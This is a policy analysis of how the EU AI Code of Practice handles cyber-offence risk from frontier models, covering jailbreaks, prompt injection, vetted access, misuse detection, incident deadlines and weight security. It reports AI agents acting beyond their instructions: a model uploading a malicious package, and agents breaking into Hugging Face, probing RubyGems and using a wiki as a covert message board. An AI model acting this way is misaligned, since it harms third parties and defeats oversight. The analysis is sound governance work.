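The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold and listed cyber operations as a capability that needed further study. The company has adjusted safeguards by comparing its models. For example, it gave Claude Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because Sonnet 5 was much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it wrote that models of this class "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks", but this was a judgement rather than a measurable threshold. Because Anthropic has signed the Code, the framework it gives the AI Office must include measurable tiers for cyber offence.

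The three approaches could classify the same model differently. An expensive model that finds new flaws on its own might count as Critical for OpenAI without cutting attackers' costs enough to meet Google's older threshold. A cheap model that writes convincing phishing emails might meet Google's threshold without counting as Critical for OpenAI. The AI Office therefore cannot compare providers by the names of their tiers. It needs results from the same tests run on every provider's models, and the UK institute expects to test other companies' leading models.

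### Refusals and filters

The Code lets the provider choose its safeguards, but they must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. The provider must also consider how it distributes the model, since refusals give little protection once the weights are public.

The most basic safeguard is to train the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers reward it for declining them, while trying to keep it helpful with legitimate work. Attackers respond with "jailbreaks", prompts that trick the model into cooperating. The security-tester story used against Claude is a simple example.

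OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on jailbreaks written by other models. In one set of tests, half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to create the training data, to check that Astra had not just learned to recognise familiar tricks. In another, attackers could adjust their approach after each answer, and OpenAI counted a success only if Astra gave no harmful help in any attempt. This is a sensible standard, since an attacker needs to succeed only once. OpenAI reported that Astra was more robust than its earlier models in both sets of tests.

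Coding agents must also resist instructions from people other than their user. A web page or file may contain text telling the agent to steal passwords, a method known as prompt injection. In OpenAI's tests of such attacks, the defence's success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so about one-eighteenth as many attacks got through. This protection might not have helped in the Nx case, because the malware started the agent and gave it instructions in the user's place.

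Filters work outside the model, usually as smaller programs that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. A provider can update a filter in hours without retraining the main model, and can apply stricter settings to suspicious customers. OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra itself to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

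When the filters on Claude Fable 5 block a request, Anthropic passes it to the less capable Opus 4.8 and tells the user. This lets legitimate users continue working, but it also gives attackers a second chance to get help. Attackers have already misused Opus models, so Opus 4.8 needs good safeguards too.

Filters and refusals are limited because they depend mostly on the content of a request. A security tester and a criminal may ask for the same exploit, so a filter strict enough to stop the criminal will also stop the tester. The provider can treat them differently only if it knows who they are.

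### Mythos, Project Glasswing and vetted access

The Code lists limiting access to vetted users as one possible safeguard, with access widened later if monitoring raises no concerns. The best-known example is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders and providers of critical software in April 2026. Under the Code, this corresponds to restricting a model's release because its risks are not yet acceptable for the general public. The Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking the rules, so Anthropic would have risked little from the Commission by releasing the model more widely.

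Anthropic took a similar approach in June. The public model, Fable 5, had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. In Mythos 5, Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards for a small number of trusted partners, starting with those in Glasswing. A US order interrupted access to both models for almost three weeks.

Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same underlying model, so the Commission would very probably treat them as one. The Code also supports treating them together, because it requires a provider to consider a model's most advanced versions and those with few or no safeguards. Anthropic therefore could not meet its duties by assessing Fable 5 alone.

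The arrangement also depends heavily on the filters, because an attacker who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have roughly the abilities that Anthropic reserved for its partners. OpenAI faces the same problem. GPT-6 Astra, its public model, scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a given flaw. GPT-6 Cyber, which only approved customers can use, scored 48.5%. If OpenAI ran the two tests in the same way, the public model is not far behind the restricted one, and most of the protection comes from what OpenAI prevents the public model from doing.

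OpenAI gives vetted users access through a programme called Daybreak. It planned to open Astra's advanced cyber abilities first to a group of testers and then to members of Daybreak Blue, for defensive use. It has since offered GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers in Daybreak Red, and the rest of that group is due to get access later.

Vetting works well against criminals who pose as security testers, as attackers did in 2025, because they have to deceive the provider's staff as well as the model. It works less well against stolen access keys, because the provider expects approved customers to use the model for hacking and may not notice anything wrong. Approved organisations therefore need better account security than ordinary customers, and the provider should check that they have permission to test the systems they target.

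Vetting also does not address what a model does on its own. Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners when it uploaded a malicious package to a public library during a misconfigured test. OpenAI has tried to reduce this danger in its GPT-6 Cyber model, which *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set.

Restricting a model's release also gives defenders only limited time. GPT-5.5 later matched the early version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, becoming the second model to complete an attack on one of the institute's ranges, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

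### Should providers set their own tiers?

Critics can fairly object that the Code lets each company decide what counts as dangerous. A provider that wants to release a model quickly can set a risk tier just above the model's test scores, or define one so vaguely that nobody can show the model has reached it. The provider also chooses which safeguards apply once a model reaches a tier. GPT-6 Astra reached the top level of OpenAI's framework, and OpenAI released it four weeks after concluding that it might be at that level.

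Letting providers set their own tiers makes sense because a tier fixed in law would soon be out of date, as the UK institute learned when models solved Zero Energy the first time it tested them. Providers also know more than regulators about how their models work and what they will be able to do next. They must still justify their tiers to the AI Office, and external evaluators can contradict their results. OpenAI also gave its own model the highest rating, which suggests that companies do not always choose the most convenient answer.

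That rating creates a problem under the Code, which requires a provider to have at least one tier for cyber offence that its model has not reached. OpenAI's public framework has no level above Critical, so the company needs to add one unless the version it gave the AI Office already contains it. The requirement matters because a provider with no further tier has not committed in advance to what it will do when its next model is better at hacking.

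The criticism applies more strongly to what happens once a model reaches a tier than to how the model is measured. Outsiders can repeat a test, as the UK institute did in effect, but they have no standard for deciding whether a filter and a vetting programme make a model rated Critical acceptable. The Commission could narrow this gap without writing the tiers itself. It could name a few tests whose results every provider must report, update the tests often, and publish the level of protection it expects at different scores.

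### The cost to defenders

Safeguards against attackers also get in the way of people who protect systems. At launch, the public version of GPT-6 Astra could help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws, but OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits. Defenders also write exploits, to prove that a flaw is real and help persuade busy software teams to fix it first. Anthropic has acknowledged that Fable 5's precautions are imperfect and may hinder legitimate work, according to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*.

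Safeguards burden some defenders more than others. A large bank can apply for vetted access and wait for approval, but a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may not know the programme exists. Criminals can get around the safeguards by using stolen accounts or open-weight models. If safeguards stop more defenders than attackers, they could leave everyone less safe.

Providers can reply that defenders keep most of what they need. A model that finds a flaw and writes the fix is useful even if it refuses to write the exploit, and vetted users can get the restricted abilities. The flaws GPT-6 Cyber found in Firefox show that a vetted-access programme can help millions of people who aren't in it. The Code also encourages providers to develop precise safeguards that reduce a risk while preserving useful abilities, though it says these take more technical effort.

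That reply is convincing only if vetted access is easy to get. A provider could reserve places for hospitals, small public bodies and maintainers of free software, and publish how long approval takes and how many applicants it rejects. It could also measure how often its filters block legitimate security work, as it does for attacks they miss. Without both figures, the AI Office can't tell whether a stricter filter has reduced the risk of an attack or only slowed defenders down.

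## Monitoring and incident reporting after release

Some attackers will get past a model's safeguards, however well the provider tests it. The Code therefore requires the provider to keep monitoring the model while it is on the market and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, both of which depend on the provider noticing the misuse.

### How providers notice misuse

Detection usually starts with classifiers, which score requests or whole conversations for signs of misuse. Attacks are so rare among ordinary conversations that even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a model in a day, and 100 of these are part of an attack. A classifier that catches 90% of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce:

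100 × 0.9 = 90 correct flags

9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct, and no company wants to close 10,000 innocent accounts a day.

Counting flags per account works much better. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from a million customers with ten each, and ten of those customers are the attackers. If investigators look only at accounts with at least three flags in a day, they will almost certainly find all ten attackers, and random errors will add an innocent customer about once every eight days. In practice, errors cluster in certain accounts, because a professional security tester may set off the classifier all day.

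Attackers can also spread their work across accounts. The activist who used stolen API keys switched between them, so the provider might have flagged each key only once or twice. To catch someone like that, a provider has to link accounts, for example through shared network addresses or near-identical instructions.

Other leads come from outside the company. A victim may find traces of an AI agent in its records, or another AI company may warn that a customer it banned has switched providers. Malware that calls a commercial model needs an access key, so a researcher who finds the key in the code can tell the provider which account to check. Large providers also have threat intelligence teams, which follow known hacking groups and compare their tools and addresses with the providers' records.

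### What monitoring the Code requires

Under Measure 3.5, a provider must gather information about its model's abilities and effects to judge whether the risk is still acceptable and whether the Model Report needs updating. A provider that runs products built on the model, such as a chatbot or a coding agent, must also monitor the model in those products.

The European Commission's text of the Code gives eleven examples of monitoring methods, including collecting user feedback, paying people who report flaws, watching software repositories and public forums, and analysing records of inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy. A provider must consider the examples but does not have to use any of them. Under the text, it could therefore decide not to analyse its records.

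A company that sells access to a model with strong hacking skills would find that decision hard to defend. Monitoring has to be "appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for its purpose. Anthropic's published cases show how much a provider can learn from its own records. Commission officials said in July 2026 that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). In October, Henna Virkkunen said the AI Office's requests to companies covered "monitoring how models are used", as Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported.

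Measure 3.5 makes one form of monitoring compulsory. Unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", the provider must give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The provider normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The evaluators can find weak safeguards, but they do not see other customers' conversations, so they are unlikely to discover an attack in progress.

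For serious incidents, Measure 9.1 requires the provider to consider the same examples and review outside sources, such as police and media reports, research papers and incident databases. The provider must also tell users, downstream developers and others about any direct channels for reporting incidents. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has since opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for downstream providers. The provider of an open-weight model may have to rely almost entirely on outside sources like these.

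Neither measure requires the provider to warn victims. Anthropic notified the organisations affected by the 2025 espionage campaign, but the Code requires a provider only to report what, "if anything", it has done about an incident. This is a serious omission, because a quick warning could let a victim change its passwords before the attacker returns.

### Deadlines for reports

The fixed deadlines for reporting a serious incident come from Measure 9.3 of the Code. Article 55 sets none, so a company that has not signed the Code has no fixed deadline. For signatories, the time runs from when they become aware that their model was involved, or that it was reasonably likely to have been.

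| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Measure 9.2 lists nine items that the provider must report. The first report covers seven of them:

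- the dates of the incident
- the harm and the victims
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the evidence of its involvement
- the provider's response
- any action it recommends to the authorities

The provider must record what it doesn't yet know. Later reports add any related patterns from monitoring and an analysis of the causes, including the attacker's inputs and any safeguards that failed.

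The provider must update its report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An incident counts as resolved once the provider has taken steps to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the risk, even if the attacker has not been caught.

The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, points out that the form has no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

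### An example by date

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a provider discovers that a customer used its model to break into several companies. On 10 March it learns that the same customer also used the model against a power grid operator and destroyed control equipment. By 20 April it has closed the accounts, fixed the weakness in its safeguards and reassessed the risk. If it files each report on the last permitted day, the timetable is:

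| Day | Date | Event or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | Provider discovers the company breaches |
| 5 | 6 March | First report on the breaches |
| 9 | 10 March | Provider learns of the grid disruption |
| 11 | 12 March | First report on the grid |
| 33 | 3 April | Update on the breaches |
| 39 | 9 April | Update on the grid |
| 50 | 20 April | Provider resolves both incidents |
| 110 | 19 June | Final reports on both |

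The first deadline falls on a Saturday. Other parts of the Code specify "business days" but this one does not, so weekends presumably count.

The two-day deadline applies here because the attacker destroyed equipment. If the operator had restored everything within hours, the disruption would probably not have been irreversible, and the provider could have treated it as a serious cybersecurity breach, with a report due on 15 March. But a provider can hardly find out within two days whether damage to someone else's power grid is permanent, so it would be safer to assume that it is and correct the report later.

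The Code also lets a provider add similar incidents to its reports on the first one if they occur "within the reporting timelines". The better reading is that the grid attack still needs a separate report by 12 March. Destroying grid equipment is not very similar to breaking into a company, and if the provider could wait for the update on 3 April, a two-day deadline would become 24 days.

A provider that searches its records less thoroughly learns of its model's involvement later and so gets a later deadline. The duty to review police and media reports only partly makes up for this, because victims rarely know which model an attacker used. A diligent provider may also have to report before it understands what happened. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation, so a five-day deadline would have fallen about halfway through.

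### Which incidents count

The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). It does not mention cybersecurity breaches. The firm notes that companies have criticised many of the definition's terms as vague.

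The Code adds the "serious cybersecurity breach" to the incidents to be reported, but it also provides that the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. A provider could therefore argue that it need not report the theft of a company's trade secrets if nothing else was damaged. The argument would be weaker if the attacker took personal data, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. A signatory that relied on this argument would also be ignoring a deadline it had agreed to.

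The Code also does not settle how much the model must have contributed. The model's involvement must have led to the incident "directly or indirectly", which clearly covers a model that found the way in or wrote the phishing email. It less clearly covers a model that explained a well-known flaw the attacker could have looked up. A model that only sorted the stolen files did not cause the breach, but it may have helped cause the extortion that followed. The Act's preamble is stricter, since it refers to cases where the model's development or use "causes" a serious incident.

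Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* argues that the Commission's draft guidelines on Article 73, which cover high-risk AI systems, would not clearly have required the espionage campaign to be reported, because the harm came from many small, harmless-looking tasks together. The Code is better suited to such a campaign because it requires the provider to describe the whole chain of events.

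A failed attack usually does not need its own report. The Code calls it a "near miss" if it could have become a serious incident. When a provider reports an incident, it must include any near misses that seem connected to it, and a near miss can also be a reason to update the Model Report. But if an attacker spends a week trying to break into a power station with a model's help and fails, the Code sets no deadline for telling the AI Office. Three of the four categories of reportable incident in the state laws of California, New York and Illinois also require actual harm, according to LawAI, a research institute.

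Incidents in which OpenAI's agents acted without instructions suggest that a company may read the duty to report incidents narrowly. OpenAI notified the AI Office after its models broke into Hugging Face. But according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the company did not file a formal report about a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages. Independent researchers had reported that OpenAI's agents tried to exploit a flaw there. OpenAI said the agents had used the library for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempt.

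Press reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported another case, in which its agents used a German-language wiki as an improvised message board. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that it had not, while The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cited the Commission as confirming that it had. The Next Web noted that nobody had demonstrated measurable harm, so it was not obvious that any reporting deadline applied. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the Hugging Face breach reportable but warn that future incidents may not qualify.

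It is also unclear whether the victims must be in the EU. Measure 9.3 sets no such condition, but *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg's sources, that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether their models' break-ins had affected any EU organisations. A provider may not know within five days where every victim is, so it should report without waiting to find out.

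### Stolen and resold access

The model's provider has to report an incident even if the attacker used a customer's account with a stolen key, because the Code's test is whether the model's involvement led to the incident. Article 55 imposes no duty on that customer, who may still have to report the theft to a different authority under security law.

Illegal resellers make misuse harder to trace. They pass many people's requests through a few accounts, so the provider sees attacks mixed with homework and ordinary programming and cannot reliably tell the buyers apart. Closing the accounts stops all the buyers for a while, but it does not reveal which buyer attacked whom.

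The reseller may also lie about which model it is selling, like the group that sold fake access to Claude. If police seized a buyer's computer after an attack, the evidence might point to Anthropic, which would find nothing in its records. The provider of the model actually used might never hear of the case. The AI Office could ask every large provider to search its records for the same times, addresses and phrases.

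Legitimate intermediaries create a milder version of the problem. Many businesses use a model through a cloud company or another firm's product, and these intermediaries may hold records that the model's provider cannot see. The Code requires the provider to make it easier for intermediaries to report incidents, but it does not require intermediaries to report them. The provider can close most of this gap with contracts that require intermediaries to pass on signs of misuse within a day or two.

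### Reports from victims and software makers

The attacked organisation often has to report sooner than the provider. Under the NIS2 Directive, the operators it covers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report within a month of that notification. They report to the national cybersecurity authority or to a CSIRT, a national team that helps organisations deal with attacks. NIS2 also covers incidents that were merely capable of causing severe disruption, so an operator may have to report an attack that the model's provider could treat as a near miss.

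Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe incidents affecting their products' security. They must report within 24 hours and give more details within 72 hours. The final report on a flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and the final report on an incident is due within a month of the 72-hour notification. The reports go to a CSIRT and to ENISA through a shared platform.

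The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law (2026) warned that as AI uncovers more flaws, companies may struggle to meet these deadlines and ENISA may struggle to handle the number of reports. The Commission's July 2026 action plan on cybersecurity and AI includes updating the platform. The reporting burden will probably grow more slowly than the number of discoveries, since makers do not have to report a flaw before attackers exploit it.

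Suppose the customer in the example above broke into five companies through an unknown flaw in one program. All five lost personal data, and NIS2 covers three of them.

| Who reports | To whom | First deadline | Number of first reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 or 5 days | 2 |
| Grid operator and three of the companies | National cybersecurity authority or CSIRT | 24 hours | 4 |
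| Maker of the program | CSIRT and ENISA | 24 hours | 1 |
| All five companies | Data protection authorities | 72 hours | 5 |

One attack by a customer of the model provider has produced 12 initial reports, possibly in several countries and languages. The grid operator knows that its equipment failed, the software maker knows which flaw the attacker used, and the model provider has the attacker's instructions. Investigators would have to combine the reports to understand the attack.

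The rules do little to connect the reports that the AI Office and national authorities receive about the same attack. Under NIS2, national authorities warn other affected countries about cross-border incidents and send ENISA anonymised summaries every three months. But the directive is older than the AI Act and has no provision for sending copies to the AI Office. Operators must indicate in an early warning whether they suspect a malicious act, but they need not mention AI. The AI Office and national authorities can choose to share information, subject to confidentiality rules, but they first have to realise that their reports concern the same attack.

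The Commission has proposed a single entry point, run by ENISA, where companies could file reports under several EU laws. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the portal would forward NIS2 notifications to the right national authorities without changing what companies must report or when. Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification* notes that the proposal left out AI incidents. *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), from the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, calls for the portal to cover the AI Act too.

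Including the AI Act would be worthwhile if the portal also alerted authorities to reports with matching dates, addresses or malware. However, Slaughter and May's *EU proposes single entry point for cyber incident reporting* describes worries that ENISA would store a large amount of sensitive data and that the portal could become a "single point of failure". Those worries look more serious since the October 2026 attack on the Commission. ENISA could reduce the risk by forwarding full reports and storing only the details it needs to match them.

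The Commission has tried to limit duplicate reporting for high-risk AI systems. Its draft guidelines would let operators already subject to equivalent rules, such as those in NIS2, report only fundamental rights violations under Article 73, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. The guidelines do not cover the duties of model providers, and a similar exemption for them would be a mistake, because the victim's report cannot replace the provider's record of what the attacker asked the model to do.

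### Privacy and the burden of reporting

People tell chatbots about their illnesses and legal disputes, and companies give coding agents confidential source code. If staff read every flagged conversation in the classifier example, these would include more than 3.6 million innocent ones a year. Waiting for several flags on one account would spare nearly all of those customers from review, so better detection can also reduce intrusion.

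Monitoring is harder to reconcile with data protection when attackers work slowly or switch accounts. To connect their activity, a provider has to keep records for weeks and compare customers with each other. EU data protection law allows it to keep personal data only as long as it needs to, and the possibility that a customer will turn out to be a hacker could justify keeping almost anything. A reasonable compromise is to delete ordinary conversations quickly and keep less revealing data, such as times, volumes and network addresses, for longer. Staff would open a conversation only after the account had met a set threshold. For serious incidents, the Code requires providers to keep the relevant documentation for at least five years.

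Some business customers want the provider to keep no record of their requests. This protects their secrets, but if an attacker steals such a customer's key, the provider may be unable to reconstruct the attack. Providers could limit these arrangements to customers they have vetted, and withhold the model's strongest hacking abilities from accounts for which they keep no records.

The reporting burden depends mainly on where the AI Office sets the threshold. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse in a year. Reporting each ban would have meant more than two reports a day from one company, most of them probably about attempts that harmed nobody. If the threshold were very high, the AI Office would hear only about disasters. Regulators have little experience to guide this choice, because only the EU and China had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI by July 2025,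 according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

The Commission could reserve individual reports for serious incidents and ask for quarterly figures on the rest, such as how many accounts a provider banned for hacking, how many used stolen keys, and how many failed attacks targeted critical infrastructure. A failed attack on a power station would then at least be counted, and a provider that reported no misuse would have to explain how it had checked for it.

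## State actors as users and as thieves of models

Closing accounts and reporting incidents can end a criminal's campaign, because a criminal has limited money and may face arrest. A foreign government protects its intelligence officers and can pay for new accounts, skilled staff and years of effort. A state may want to steal a model as well as use it, and many states use models lawfully for their own defence.

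### States behind ordinary accounts

The definition of cyber offence in the European Commission's Code refers to "malicious actors" and does not mention states. It does not limit the term to criminals, so a provider has to consider foreign intelligence services and the groups that work for them.

Testing is more expensive when a provider's risk scenarios include states, because testers have to be as capable as the attackers in those scenarios. Few companies could match a government agency with hundreds of specialists. A provider can save effort by writing scenarios only about small gangs, unless the AI Office objects.

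States seldom open accounts under their own names. *Cybersecurity*, a written question to the Commission (Motreanu, 2025), summarised ENISA's analysis of nearly 4,900 incidents. Groups aligned with Russia, China and North Korea featured prominently, and most member states had reported at least one attempted intrusion linked to such groups. These may be contractors or criminal gangs, and their accounts look like any other customer's.

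Some providers refuse customers from certain countries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that the company does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Without the restriction on subsidiaries, a Chinese company could sign up through an office in another country.

Resellers get around both rules with networks of fraudulent accounts, some of them on cloud platforms that also offer Claude. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 accounts at once. When the company closed an account, a new one replaced it. The Chinese state-sponsored group behind the 2025 espionage campaign also got access to Claude despite the ban.

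Anthropic has tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the categories fraudsters had exploited most, but a state can still conceal its identity by using a front company.

The provider can also try to identify who is behind an account by comparing network addresses, payment details and information attached to requests. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to individual researchers at a Chinese AI company this way. Intelligence officers are likely to be more careful. But a provider can close an account without knowing which government is behind it, so uncertainty about the culprit is mainly a problem for governments that want to respond.

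These measures are worthwhile because they make access slower and more expensive, but they do not stop a determined state from gaining access. They also exclude many people who have done nothing wrong, and may push some of them towards resellers.

### Stealing the weights

A state that copies a model's weights no longer needs an account, and the provider's safeguards no longer restrain it. The American research institute RAND explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief would need only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its basic structure, which the weights might reveal. It estimates that running the model would cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, while training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

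Commitment 6 of the Code requires signatories to protect their models and the physical infrastructure that holds them, so that the risk from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release is acceptable. The duty covers development as well as sale and ends when the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

The provider first sets a Security Goal, which states the attackers it intends to withstand. It must then take the measures in Appendix 4, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. They fall into five groups:

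- general security, such as strong login checks, email filtering and prompt software updates;
- protection of the weights, including a register of every copy, encryption, and alerts when someone copies them to an unapproved device;
- restrictions on the people and programs that can reach the weights, reviewed at least every six months;
- protection against insiders, including background checks on staff and barriers that stop a model from copying itself out;
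- checks that the defences work, such as practice attacks and rewards for people who report flaws.

One of the listed methods is to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At two bytes per parameter, a 400-billion-parameter model takes up:

400 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 800 gigabytes

At 100 megabytes per second, a thief could copy the model's weights in a little over two hours. Limiting outbound data to 100 kilobytes per second would stretch this to about three months, giving the security team far more time to notice. If the thief first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, copying them at the slower rate would take about 23 days. The limit must leave room for the model's answers to customers, so a busy service cannot set it this low everywhere.

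### The attacker the Code describes

The Security Goal must cover "non-state external threats", "insider threats" and "other expected threat actors". The Code defines non-state external threats as roughly ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. They have extensive attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target.

This is the only outside attacker that the Code defines. The definition of insiders includes industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, so it could cover an agent working for a state. The Code covers a state attacking from outside only as one of the "other expected threat actors", and the provider decides whether it expects such an attack.

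The non-state definition closely follows RAND's third class of attacker. RAND also has five matching security levels, each describing a system that can probably withstand that class of attack. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduce the five classes of attacker:

| RAND level | Attack the system should withstand | Approximate effort behind the attack |
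|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies and similar institutions | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years, $1 billion |

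By these estimates, a standard state operation has ten times the staff and budget of the group described in the Code, and the leading countries can carry out more than 100 such operations a year. States can also intercept communications and send people to bribe or blackmail employees.

Appendix 4 includes some protection against stronger attackers. It calls for "confidential computing" where appropriate, which keeps data protected inside the chip while a program uses it. RAND introduces this measure at level 4, which also requires isolated storage for the weights, protection against eavesdropping on equipment, and hardware that enforces the limit on outgoing data. A provider can follow Appendix 4 without meeting all of these requirements.

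A reasonable argument for the Code's lower minimum is that a rule requiring every provider to withstand attacks by every state might be impossible to follow. Even American intelligence agencies have suffered serious breaches. A provider that could not comply would have to withhold its model or claim security it did not have.

However, a leading provider would struggle to argue that it does not expect states to try to steal its models. According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), US intelligence assessments have repeatedly reported that foreign states are targeting American AI companies. Commitment 6 also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, whoever the thief is. The AI Office could therefore ask each provider which states it expects to face and what would happen if one of them stole a model. Providers must already explain in the Model Report how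 their measures meet their Security Goal and how far they follow guidance such as RAND's.

### What providers claim to withstand

Anthropic's 2025 policy set a security standard for more dangerous models, under which the company would check whether they were "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal the weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly at RAND's level 4 for some future models, such as those that can automate AI research. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following it.

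Anthropic's reason is that the overall danger depends on every developer. This is fair about theft, because a state that can't break into one company may steal a similar model from another. But it also supports a common legal minimum, and the Code's explicit minimum is one level lower than Anthropic recommends.

Anthropic aims to broadly strengthen its internal security by July 2027, and expects that the world's best-resourced attackers may one day target it. Its model found flaws in every major operating system, so they may already be doing so.

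Outsiders have little evidence for judging such claims. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) asserted that no company then met RAND's security level 3, but it presented no test results, and companies may have improved since. The AI Office can see the providers' Model Reports, including any independent security reviews. It could publish the level each company has reached without revealing how the company's defences work.

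*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what level 5 would require. The company would keep its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection, in buildings that block electronic signals, with a physical limit on how fast data could leave. Staff would enter the most sensitive areas only in pairs. The project aims to make this possible by 2028 or 2029.

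The draft acknowledges that current AI chips lack some of the necessary protections and that companies may need government help to vet staff. It is designed mainly for models that a company uses for its own research, since a network with no outside connection can't answer customers. A provider could keep its strongest model on such a network, but would need different protection for a copy that serves customers online.

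### Models exempt from protection

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is sensible, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one.

The Code does not explain how to compare two models with different strengths. A model might be worse than an open-weight one at languages and mathematics but better at finding software flaws. A provider that looked only at average scores could treat the stronger hacking model as exempt, even though a hostile state would still want it. The provider should compare hacking ability separately.

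The exemption might end the security duties for a leading model less than a year after its release, because open-weight models follow the best closed ones so closely at hacking. Article 55 contains no such exemption, so the provider would still owe an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" under the Act itself.

Even if a provider's weights were perfectly protected, a state could learn the methods used to produce them and train its own model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite evidence that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. These methods can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and experts consulted for the study were most worried about human sources. The Code's general security measures help protect the methods, but its specific protections concern the weights.

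### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, using only its answers. In 2024, RAND listed this among the ways to steal a model. Developers often distil their own models, so the method is not improper in itself.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. By its count, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for over 150,000, or about 1% of the total.

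All three companies targeted Claude's reasoning or its ability to work as an agent, and two also focused on coding. Among other techniques, DeepSeek reportedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which gave the company material for training its own model to reason. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its launch.

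OpenAI made a similar accusation, telling a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security. Fortune (2026) asked where misconduct ends and standard industry practice begins. Using false accounts to evade a ban is easier to condemn than training on another model's answers, but Anthropic described both as part of the same attack.

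The accusations are plausible, since two developers reported similar conduct and Anthropic described several kinds of evidence. But Anthropic did not publish the records, and it has a commercial interest in stopping competitors and a political interest in supporting export controls on chips. It also did not show that the Chinese government ordered the copying. The concern is that a government could later use the resulting models for attacks, or that the companies could publish them for anyone to download.

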